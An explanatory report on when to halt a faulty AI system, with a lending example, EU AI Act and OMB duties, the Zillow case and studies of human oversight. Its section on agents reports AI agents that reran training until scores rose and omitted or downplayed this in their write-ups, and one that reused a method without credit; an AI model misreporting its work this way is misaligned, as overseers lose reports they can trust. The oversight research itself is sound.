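Suppose the lender's approval rate jumps from 60% to 75%. A new advertising campaign may have attracted better applicants, or the credit bureau may have stopped reporting missed payments, so that people with bad records look reliable. In the second case, the lender is making 50 extra loans a day with an average default risk of about 29%. It loses an average of 1,000 on each, or 50,000 a day.

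The fallback is for officers to check applicants by hand with a second credit bureau. It costs 8,000 a day in staff time and lost business, whether or not there is a fault. If p is the probability of a fault, the lender should stop using the model when

p × 50,000 > 8,000

p > 8,000 / 50,000, or 16%

The lender should therefore stop the model even when the fault probably doesn't exist. Past alarms can help estimate p. If 6 of the last 20 alarms of this kind turned out to be real, p starts at about 30%, and leaving the model on has an expected cost of 15,000 a day.

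While people wait for more evidence, as they often prefer to, the model is either on or off. If the investigation takes equally long whether the model is on or off, the same 16% threshold applies. A one-off cost of switching raises the threshold, especially for short investigations, which leave little time to recover that cost. If calling in staff and later restarting the model costs 10,000, stopping is justified only when p is above 56% for a half-day investigation, or above 20% for a five-day one.

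The lender can justify acting earlier when the fallback covers fewer cases, because it costs less. If the suspected fault affects only phone applications, which are a fifth of the total, switching them to officers costs about 1,600 a day. If the whole 50,000 is at risk in that channel, the lender should make the switch once p passes 3.2%.

### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that money can compensate for every loss, but the lender can't take back account details that its assistant has shown to a stranger. If management priced a day of such leaks at 200,000, the threshold would be 4%, and at two million it would be 0.4%. Since nobody can defend either price, the lender should decide in advance to switch off the assistant's access to accounts at any credible sign of a leak.

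The rule can also leave out people who are harmed by a fault but don't share in the gain from running the system. Suppose a fault makes the model refuse 100 reliable applicants a day. The lender loses 250 in profit on each, or 25,000 a day, which puts its threshold for stopping at 32%. If each applicant also loses 1,000, perhaps by taking a more expensive loan elsewhere, the total loss is 125,000 a day and the threshold falls to 6.4%. The calculation also has to include applicants' losses under the fallback, or the threshold will be too low.

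The fallback may be unsafe too, and a team that has never tested it can't know whether stopping makes people safer. If the lender switched to a scorecard that used the same bureau file, it would pay for the switch and keep much of the fault. If the fallback prevented only 60% of the loss, the lender should stop when p × 30,000 exceeds 8,000, which is when p is above about 27%. A hospital that turns off a warning model may find that nurses check patients less often than they did before they had alerts. When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

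### Automatic stops and the person on call

At these costs, an automatic stop saves money if more than 16% of its stops are for real faults, so it could make five false stops for every real one and still be worth having. But staff may disable a control that keeps interrupting their work, and an outsider could learn to trigger it by submitting strange applications.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes two kinds of automatic intervention. GovernAI, a system for managing models, can quarantine or revoke a model that breaks a limit on fairness or on unfamiliar inputs. SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars, has a monitor that can keep the model from directly influencing the car when an input is unlike those the model was built for, a decision the driver has no time to make.

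A person can consider information the software lacks, such as an advertising campaign. But people are slower, and they may hesitate to switch off a colleague's model. Automatic stops therefore suit clear faults that do harm quickly, provided the stop is easy to reverse. For an ambiguous rise in approvals, the software should alert a person.

The loan model is fairly safe at night because an officer has to confirm each decision letter and can do so in the morning, but the assistant acts at any hour. If it starts moving payment dates without customers' agreement at 8 p.m. on Friday, it will have held about 1,700 conversations by 8 a.m. on Monday. If one customer in 20 asks about payment dates, the fault could affect more than 80 people. Software could switch off the tool that changes payment dates as soon as the log shows a change without a recorded "yes", while the assistant keeps answering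 questions.

Outside office hours, the data scientist or engineer on call should be able to take any measure up to switching to the fallback without asking permission, and then tell a manager. An unnecessary switch costs about 330 an hour, while a real fault costs about 2,100. For a full shutdown, the person on call should phone a named manager first and act alone if nobody answers within 15 minutes. Restarting can wait until the model's owner and the validator agree.

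This works only if the lender judges a stop by what the person knew at the time. If people stop the model whenever the probability of a fault is 30%, seven in ten of their stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If the lender blames an employee for one of these, that employee will wait longer before stopping the model next time.

### Legal duties to stop and report

Four provisions of the EU AI Act deal with stopping, correcting or reporting on high-risk systems. In the US, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies.

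| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | Design the system so that overseers can intervene or halt it in a safe state | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| Article 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authority | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
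| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | Formally applies since August 2, 2026 |
| M-25-21 | US federal agency | Stop using high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards | Deadline passed on April 3, 2026 |

For AI built into regulated products, all three of the later EU dates are August 2, 2028. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex also lets the Commission limit how Articles 14 and 20, among others, apply to products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these limits.

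Under the European Commission's *Article 20* text, a provider must act immediately, even without proof, if it has "reason to consider" that its system doesn't comply. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 26(5), as published by the European Commission, uses similar wording for deployers. Neither article sets a probability, so the lender can't treat its 16% as a legal threshold. The exception that lets banks rely on their existing governance rules covers only monitoring, not suspension.

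The European Commission's *Article 73* text gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a loan model that discriminates could qualify, but one that only makes unprofitable loans probably would not.

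It is unclear whether anyone has to report yet. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. But the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

According to Jordan (2025), in *Accelerating Federal AI*, OMB issued M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, and gave agencies 365 days to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and OMB presumes that this includes decisions on federal loans. The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and a way to appeal. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that lacks them.

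An agency must therefore stop even an accurate system if nobody has tested it properly. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that agencies must now disclose these waivers publicly. Disclosure matters because the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants to keep the system.

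### Zillow's late stop

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 through its Zillow Offers program. It made owners cash offers, did light repairs on the houses it bought and tried to resell them within months. Zillow based each offer on its pricing model's estimate of what the house would sell for after repairs.

In 2021 Zillow wanted to buy houses faster. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that managers had raised offers to compete with rivals and had limited how far pricing staff could question the algorithm's prices. Shareholders who sued the company similarly alleged that it had added markups to the model's prices. Zillow bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032.

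On October 18, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of repairs. On November 2 it closed the program and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to take over. The business lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

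Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Opendoor, a rival, kept buying in the same market, which suggests Zillow's own decisions mattered too. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, after the market turned, which gives Barton's explanation some support.

Another explanation is that owners have better information about their houses than a model does. Suppose the model's estimates are right on average, their errors have a standard deviation of 5%, and owners accept only offers above what their house is worth. Zillow would then overpay by about 4% on the houses it bought. Offering more than the estimate would add to the loss. Slow repairs would too, because Zillow would own each house for longer while the market changed.

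The public evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Zillow could have limited the damage from all of them by capping its purchases until it had sold enough houses to compare sale prices with the forecasts. Instead, it more than doubled its purchases in one quarter while unsold houses accumulated.

### Alarms that lead to no action

A review by Nirujan and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers 44 studies of how to put responsible-AI principles into practice in production. They found many tools that detect, document or control one part of a system's life, but few that connect a warning to a responsible person, a decision and a record of what happened. The studies covered human oversight less than topics such as auditing. Many acknowledged that people should review a system, but fewer explained who should do it or how the reviewers' decisions would change the system.

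One study in the review found that alert fatigue can lead teams to ignore their monitors or turn them off. Another, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that developers were much more likely to use simple tools for tracking experiments than tools for monitoring drift. Nirujan and colleagues say this is partly because monitoring often means rebuilding part of the pipeline.

Two reviewers independently judged 455 full papers to choose the review's studies, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have chosen different studies. The review also covers mainly published research, much of it on prototypes, and companies may have incident procedures that they don't publish. The finding is still plausible because it matches what participants in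 NIST's workshops reported.

The lender can close this gap by specifying, for every serious alarm, who must respond, by when, and what action they may take. If they miss the deadline, the alarm should go to someone else.

### Preserving evidence and finding the cause

Engineers will want to fix the fault as soon as the harm has stopped, but doing so may overwrite the evidence. They should first copy the model, settings, input files, logs and any documents the assistant used. After a serious incident, Article 73 will also bar a provider from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The lender can keep the original intact by working on a copy.

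Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for a lender that must wait twelve months before a loan counts as a default. Financial institutions have to keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law requires. Logs may also lack the right information. Nirujan and colleagues studied 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers mostly logged technical measures and rarely recorded results for subgroups.

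To prove that a copy is unchanged, the lender can store its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A change to the file produces a different hash. The lender can also compare hashes to check that the model in production is the one the validator approved.

The team can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. In the rising approvals example, the team can rerun the same applications using the second credit bureau's data on missed payments. If the approval rate falls from 75% to 60%, the first bureau's file explains the rise. If it stays at 75%, the campaign is a more likely cause.

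When many parts have changed, a causal map can narrow the search for the fault. The team maps how the outside world, the data and the model affect one another, and software then estimates how much each possible source contributed to the observed change. This can prevent needless retraining when the fault is in the pipeline. But the software can't find a cause that is missing from the map.

The team also needs to know why its checks missed the fault. A missing column should have failed a data check before it affected a loan.

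### Correcting past decisions and restarting

A repaired model doesn't help people who have already received a wrong decision. If the bureau fault lasted six days, the lender made 300 extra loans, and about 88 of those borrowers can be expected to default. The lender can't simply cancel the contracts, but it can contact all 300 borrowers early and offer lower payments to those who need them.

People refused by mistake need a different remedy. The phone-app fault caused 120 mistaken refusals a month, but the lender doesn't know which ones they were, so it has to recalculate the scores of all 920 phone applicants it refused that month. If the new score changes the model's proposal, an officer should decide the case without seeing the earlier decision. Applicants shouldn't have to ask for this, because most of them don't know there was a fault.

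The lender must also correct the faulty records before it trains another model on them. It should keep the 300 loans in the data, because it would normally have refused these borrowers and has few other ways to learn how such people repay.

Before restarting, the team should repeat all the release tests, since a repair can break something else. It should also test the cases that went wrong, but hide half of them from whoever makes the repair. Otherwise the new version may handle only the cases its developer saw. If a fault used to affect 1% of the assistant's conversations, the team needs about 300 in a row without it to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Twenty conversations without the fault are weak evidence, because the old version would produce such a run about four times in five.

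The repaired system can then return in stages, starting with shadow running and a small share of customers, while the fallback stays ready. The validator should approve each stage, and the cases that failed should stay in the test set for later releases.

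## How well data scientists perform as overseers

The lender relies on data scientists to find faults that loan officers can't see in individual files. Data scientists have the statistical training to tell a fault from random variation, but experiments give mixed evidence on whether they find such faults.

### Misreading a model's explanations

Data scientists often inspect a model with an interpretability tool, which charts how much each input contributes to the predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues described how 11 data scientists at a large technology company used one of two such tools to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about common problems and built those problems into the exercise.

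| Built-in problem | Found by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994, and a question asked whether the model would work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

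The average participant found about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Participants did best when the question pointed to the problem. High earners' missing ages had been filled in as 38, so predicted income jumped at exactly that age. One participant saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

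The false 38s resemble the zeros in the lender's "years in current job" column. If each reviewer has a four-in-eleven chance of noticing such a fault, at least one of three independent reviewers would find it about 74% of the time. For the employer with three names, the chance that at least one would notice is 25%. A script that lists the most common values in each column would show both faults at once, so the lender shouldn't rely on people to notice them.

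Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated its readiness above neutral. No more than 5.6% could accurately explain the score on any type of chart.

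Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer were less confident that the model was reasonable, with a correlation of −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence. Participants were better at reading charts from an additive model, the type Amsterdam used for Smart Check, than charts from SHAP, a tool that explains more complex models after they are trained.

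The participants worked with unfamiliar data, and those in the survey couldn't run their own tests. The lender's data scientists know their data better and can ask colleagues. But they may still look for an explanation that fits the chart before checking whether the chart is right, the habit that caused most of the trouble in the study.

### Different answers from the same data

Competent analysts can also disagree. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams had 61 members, 38 of whom held doctorates.

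Each team's result can be expressed as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If a player with very light skin had a 0.4% chance of a red card in a match, a ratio of 1.31 would mean a chance of about 0.52% for a player with very dark skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference.

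The teams used 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or height. Their expertise and earlier beliefs did not readily explain why their results varied, and the teams whose methods peers rated more highly did not converge on one answer.

The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty of the 29 estimates were between 1.18 and 1.48, and no team found a significant difference in the opposite direction. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it is almost uninformative. The question was also ambiguous, since it could be about the raw difference between players or the difference between players who are alike in everything but skin tone. The second is closer to a test of referees' bias. Results vary much less when analysts agree on one meaning. "Does the loan model treat group B worse?" is just as ambiguous, because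 the model refuses group B twice as often but is equally precise for both groups, so the lender has to decide what the question means before anyone runs the analysis.

Before the final analyses, the teams reviewed descriptions of one another's methods without seeing the results. Each team got feedback from about five others. The teams recognized one important problem only when they compared results. Some had accounted for a player's club and league, but the data recorded these at a single date, and many players had moved during their careers. A reanalysis by one team leader suggested that accounting for club and league might explain some of the nonsignificant results.

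A validator who only reads a description of the lender's tests could miss a similar problem. For the most important results, such as the number of defaults avoided, the validator should do a separate analysis before seeing the developer's, and then investigate any differences.

### Better data, reminders and guidance

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran a randomized experiment to test what reduces bias in algorithms. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict adults' math skills from biographical details on a job application. They applied it to 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers had. About 80% of the engineers were in a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

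| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do | The comparison group |
| Data without this problem | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| The flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less erratic predictions and not from less bias |
| The flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the problem | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but worse algorithms overall than with the reminder alone |

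Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from effort, because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

The guide failed because most engineers didn't follow it. A lender that sends its staff a guide to fairness methods should check whether they followed it, for example by asking the validator to rerun the correction. It would probably gain more by spending the money on getting missing data, such as the outcomes of a few loans just above the cut-off.

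Engineers who were female, from a minority, or scored low on a test of implicit bias did not write less biased code. But two men's errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. For example, if each engineer's predictions are typically off by 10 points, averaging two engineers' predictions reduces the typical error to 8.9 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 7.1 points when their errors are uncorrelated. For the same reason, reviewers who make different mistakes are useful even if none of them is better than the others.

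Most of the engineers were early in their careers. Those in the bootcamp averaged 1.2 years' experience, and the freelancers averaged 3.9. More experienced staff might make better use of technical guidance.

### Automation bias

Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available. This is close to automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, in which a person may accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

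*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on anchoring and approval fatigue. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. Approval fatigue causes people who must approve one step after another to stop paying attention to what they approve.

Automation bias is hard to detect when the system is usually right. If a tool's analyses are right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without reading will also be right 95% of the time. The lender can tell this reviewer from a careful one only by planting known errors. Twenty planted errors a year would give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's recall, just as 20 defaults did for the model's recall among self-employed borrowers.

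### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can then legitimize flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person reviews its output, and that person gets the blame when something goes wrong. Robodebt, with its formal but hurried staff reviews, fits this description.

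Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

If oversight fails because overseers lack conditions such as power and knowledge, as some argue, that is a good reason for policies to provide them, but it doesn't show that the improved policies work. Others reply that Green's evidence is mainly about people who decide single cases. Data scientists who monitor thousands of cases do have better methods, but Kaur and colleagues' study shows that technical staff can also trust a tool they don't understand.

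Defenders of oversight can also point out that removing the reviewer leaves the algorithm unchanged. The applicant on parental leave got a loan only because an officer read the letter. Green could accept this and still ask whether officers' overrides do more good than harm overall. Public approval is harder to apply to a private lender, which has no electorate, and could be slow for minor systems. In Amsterdam, though, the people affected by Smart Check raised an important objection to it.

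The lender can produce some of the evidence Green asks for. Its officers overturn about 200 proposed refusals a month, or 2,400 a year, and approve the loans instead. The lender breaks even if 5.9% of these borrowers default. On average, each override earns it 80 if 4% default and loses it 90 if 8% default. A year of overrides is enough to distinguish either rate from 5.9%. Overrides that turn proposed approvals into refusals are harder to judge because those applicants never get a loan.

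Green's argument is strong against a policy that only requires someone to review the output, but much weaker against an organization that measures what its reviewers catch and publishes the result.

### The power to act on a finding

Good judgment doesn't prevent harm if nobody has to act on it. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had access to expert advice in 2020, when the government canceled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and an algorithm turned the rankings into grades based largely on the school's results in earlier years. A brilliant student could miss out on a top grade because no recent student at the school had earned one. In small classes, the teachers' own grades, which were generally more generous, counted for more. This favored private schools, which have more small classes.

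Ofqual's external advisers could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. They also had no control over its aim, because ministers had told Ofqual to keep the overall spread of grades similar to earlier years. Better statistics could have made the grades somewhat more accurate, but any method that met this aim had to lower many of the grades teachers had proposed. Student protests led the government to drop the algorithm on August 17, four days after publishing A-level results.

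Technical staff inside companies can be in a similar position. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Job insecurity and company incentives limited what people did about them, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that staff responsible for AI ethics struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their work was hard to express in the metrics that managers rewarded, frequent reorganizations disrupted their working relationships, and they took personal risks when they raised a problem.

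These studies rely on practitioners' accounts of their own workplaces, and people with a grievance may be more willing to take part. Managers might say that some of the concerns were mistaken or already under discussion. Even so, a data scientist who stays silent may have found something wrong.

The lender can check whether effective challenge exists in practice by recording every objection from a data scientist or validator, who answered it and what changed. If data scientists and validators raise 30 objections in a year and none changes a model or delays a release, either the objections are trivial or managers are ignoring them, and reading ten of the objections would probably show which.

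### When agents do the analysis

AI agents do a growing share of the analysis that data scientists are supposed to oversee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It also reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

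Checking a training run resembles the lender's monitoring because both involve watching measurements for signs of trouble. But a success rate doesn't show what kind of mistakes an agent makes. Suppose 20 of 100 runs have a fault. An agent that finds 19 of the faults and raises 20 false alarms is right about 79 runs, the same number as an agent that finds no faults and raises one false alarm. Before the lender lets an agent watch its loan model, it needs to know the agent's recall and false positive rate on the lender's own past faults.

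The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that in an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's charts left out uncertain outcomes, which raises the success rate. For example, if 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 20 are uncertain, the rate rises from 50% to 62.5%.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The target was to match the gain from a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

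Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye don't decide whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. They conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which reduces the value of using agents.

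An agent can make the same error as a data scientist who reports only the best of twelve months. It can do so faster, because it can train a loan model 20 times overnight and describe only the best version. A validator who reads the report would find a sensible method and a good result. The other 19 versions would appear only in the computing log.

Newer models had information about the human method and scored higher, but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. The missing credit matters for validation because a method presented as new may have known weaknesses that nobody thinks to look up.

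In another Epoch AI test, six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A report can meet most of the criteria and still have a wrong number in its main table, so that average doesn't mean 65% of the work was ready to use.

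In a third test, *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) examined 103 papers written by FARS, an automated research system. The low-scoring papers more often had weak baselines, too little statistical validation and too few checks of whether the results held under other assumptions. The lender's release tests cover the same points. However, an automated reviewer assigned the scores, and Pal and Mueller warn that such reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they assess.

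The AI system FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. A person who spent two hours on each paper would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to read what the system wrote in about two and a half weeks. Pal and Mueller address this with software that groups the papers by weakness and shows a reviewer which to read first.

### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents can also make people worse at overseeing them. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Agents also produce long records of reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming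 that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses at important steps, displays that help people regain an overview, rotation between tasks and regular practice. They wrote a position paper that draws on other people's research, some of it early or based on self-reports. It gives good reason to expect data scientists to lose skill, but it doesn't measure how quickly this happens. Agents also free up time, which data scientists could spend on harder checks.

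The lender could have a data scientist do one analysis in ten without an agent, then compare the result with the agent's. This maintains the data scientist's skill, avoids anchoring and gives some idea of the agent's error rate. Showing that the agent is reliable would take many comparisons, because even if the first ten reveal no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. The data scientist should therefore also check every analysis that could lead to a release or a shutdown.

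| Check | What an agent can do | What a person still needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Suggest other outcomes to predict | Decide whether the chosen one serves the system's purpose |
| Completeness | Summarize its runs | Confirm that the report covers every run, using a log the agent can't edit |
| Comparison | Test the model against the scorecard | Confirm that the test matches the release criteria |
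| Method | Repeat the analysis under many assumptions | Decide which version answers the question |
| Odd results | Find them and suggest causes | Ask someone who knows the process, such as the phone-app team |
| Action | Switch off a feature under a fixed rule | Take responsibility for restarting it |

### Who should oversee

The case for data scientists as overseers is strongest when a fault is visible only in the totals, as the phone-app fault was. Husain makes a similar case for having data scientists test language models. Data scientists' training also covers most of the errors that agents make, including weak baselines and selective reporting.

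Domain experts and operators know things that are missing from the data. Patrollers in India knew that poaching predictions were wrong, and a complaints officer recognizes a polite complaint that a developer would miss. Domain experts and operators may also be the first to ask whether the system should exist. But they struggle with the volume of proposals, and seeing hundreds that are mostly correct leads to automation bias.

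Many serious faults have little to do with statistics. The failures at Anthropic in 2025 involved misdirected requests, a wrong setting and a compiler bug. Software engineers are the best people to find and repair such faults, and they can usually roll a system back themselves. But an engineer may consider a system healthy when it runs as designed, even if it predicts the wrong thing.

Independent auditors don't depend on the launch for a bonus or a promotion. Researchers outside the company that made the health-care algorithm found the problem with it, and a hospital's own researchers measured how poorly Epic's sepsis model ranked patients. But auditors often arrive late and need access that the owner may refuse.

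AI monitors can read all 20,000 of the assistant's conversations without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. They are probably already better than a tired person at catching known faults with clear signs. They can also repeat an analysis under hundreds of assumptions, while the soccer study needed 29 teams to do this on a small scale. But a monitor may share blind spots with the system it watches, and someone has to test it and act on its warnings.

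Past cases give some evidence about who notices what.

| Problem | Who noticed | What helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm predicted cost instead of illness | Outside researchers | Patients' health records |
| Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more often | The city's own analysts | Results for whole groups |
| GPT-4o felt slightly "off" before release | Expert testers | Direct use of the model |
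| Claude's replies got worse in August 2025 | Users | Daily work with the product |
| Food-ordering agent passed its automated check despite 23 defects | Human reviewers | Reading the conversations |

Access to the right evidence seems to have mattered more than job title. But in each of these cases somebody found the problem and published it, so the cases can't show how many faults each group misses. None of the experiments above compared the groups on the same faults.

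A trial could compare data scientists with loan officers, engineers, outside auditors and AI monitors by giving each group the same records with known faults and the same amount of time. If one group finds 36% of the faults and another finds 60%, the trial would need about 64 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sixteen people per group could provide these if each person's records contained four faults, but more attempts would be needed if some people are much better than others. A bank regulator or an industry group could afford this more easily than a single lender.

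The trial should also run inside real organizations and record whether anyone corrects the faults, because a group that finds fewer faults can still get more of them fixed. For example, a group that finds 36% of the faults and gets three-quarters of those fixed removes 27% of all faults, while one that finds 60% and gets a third of those fixed removes 20%.
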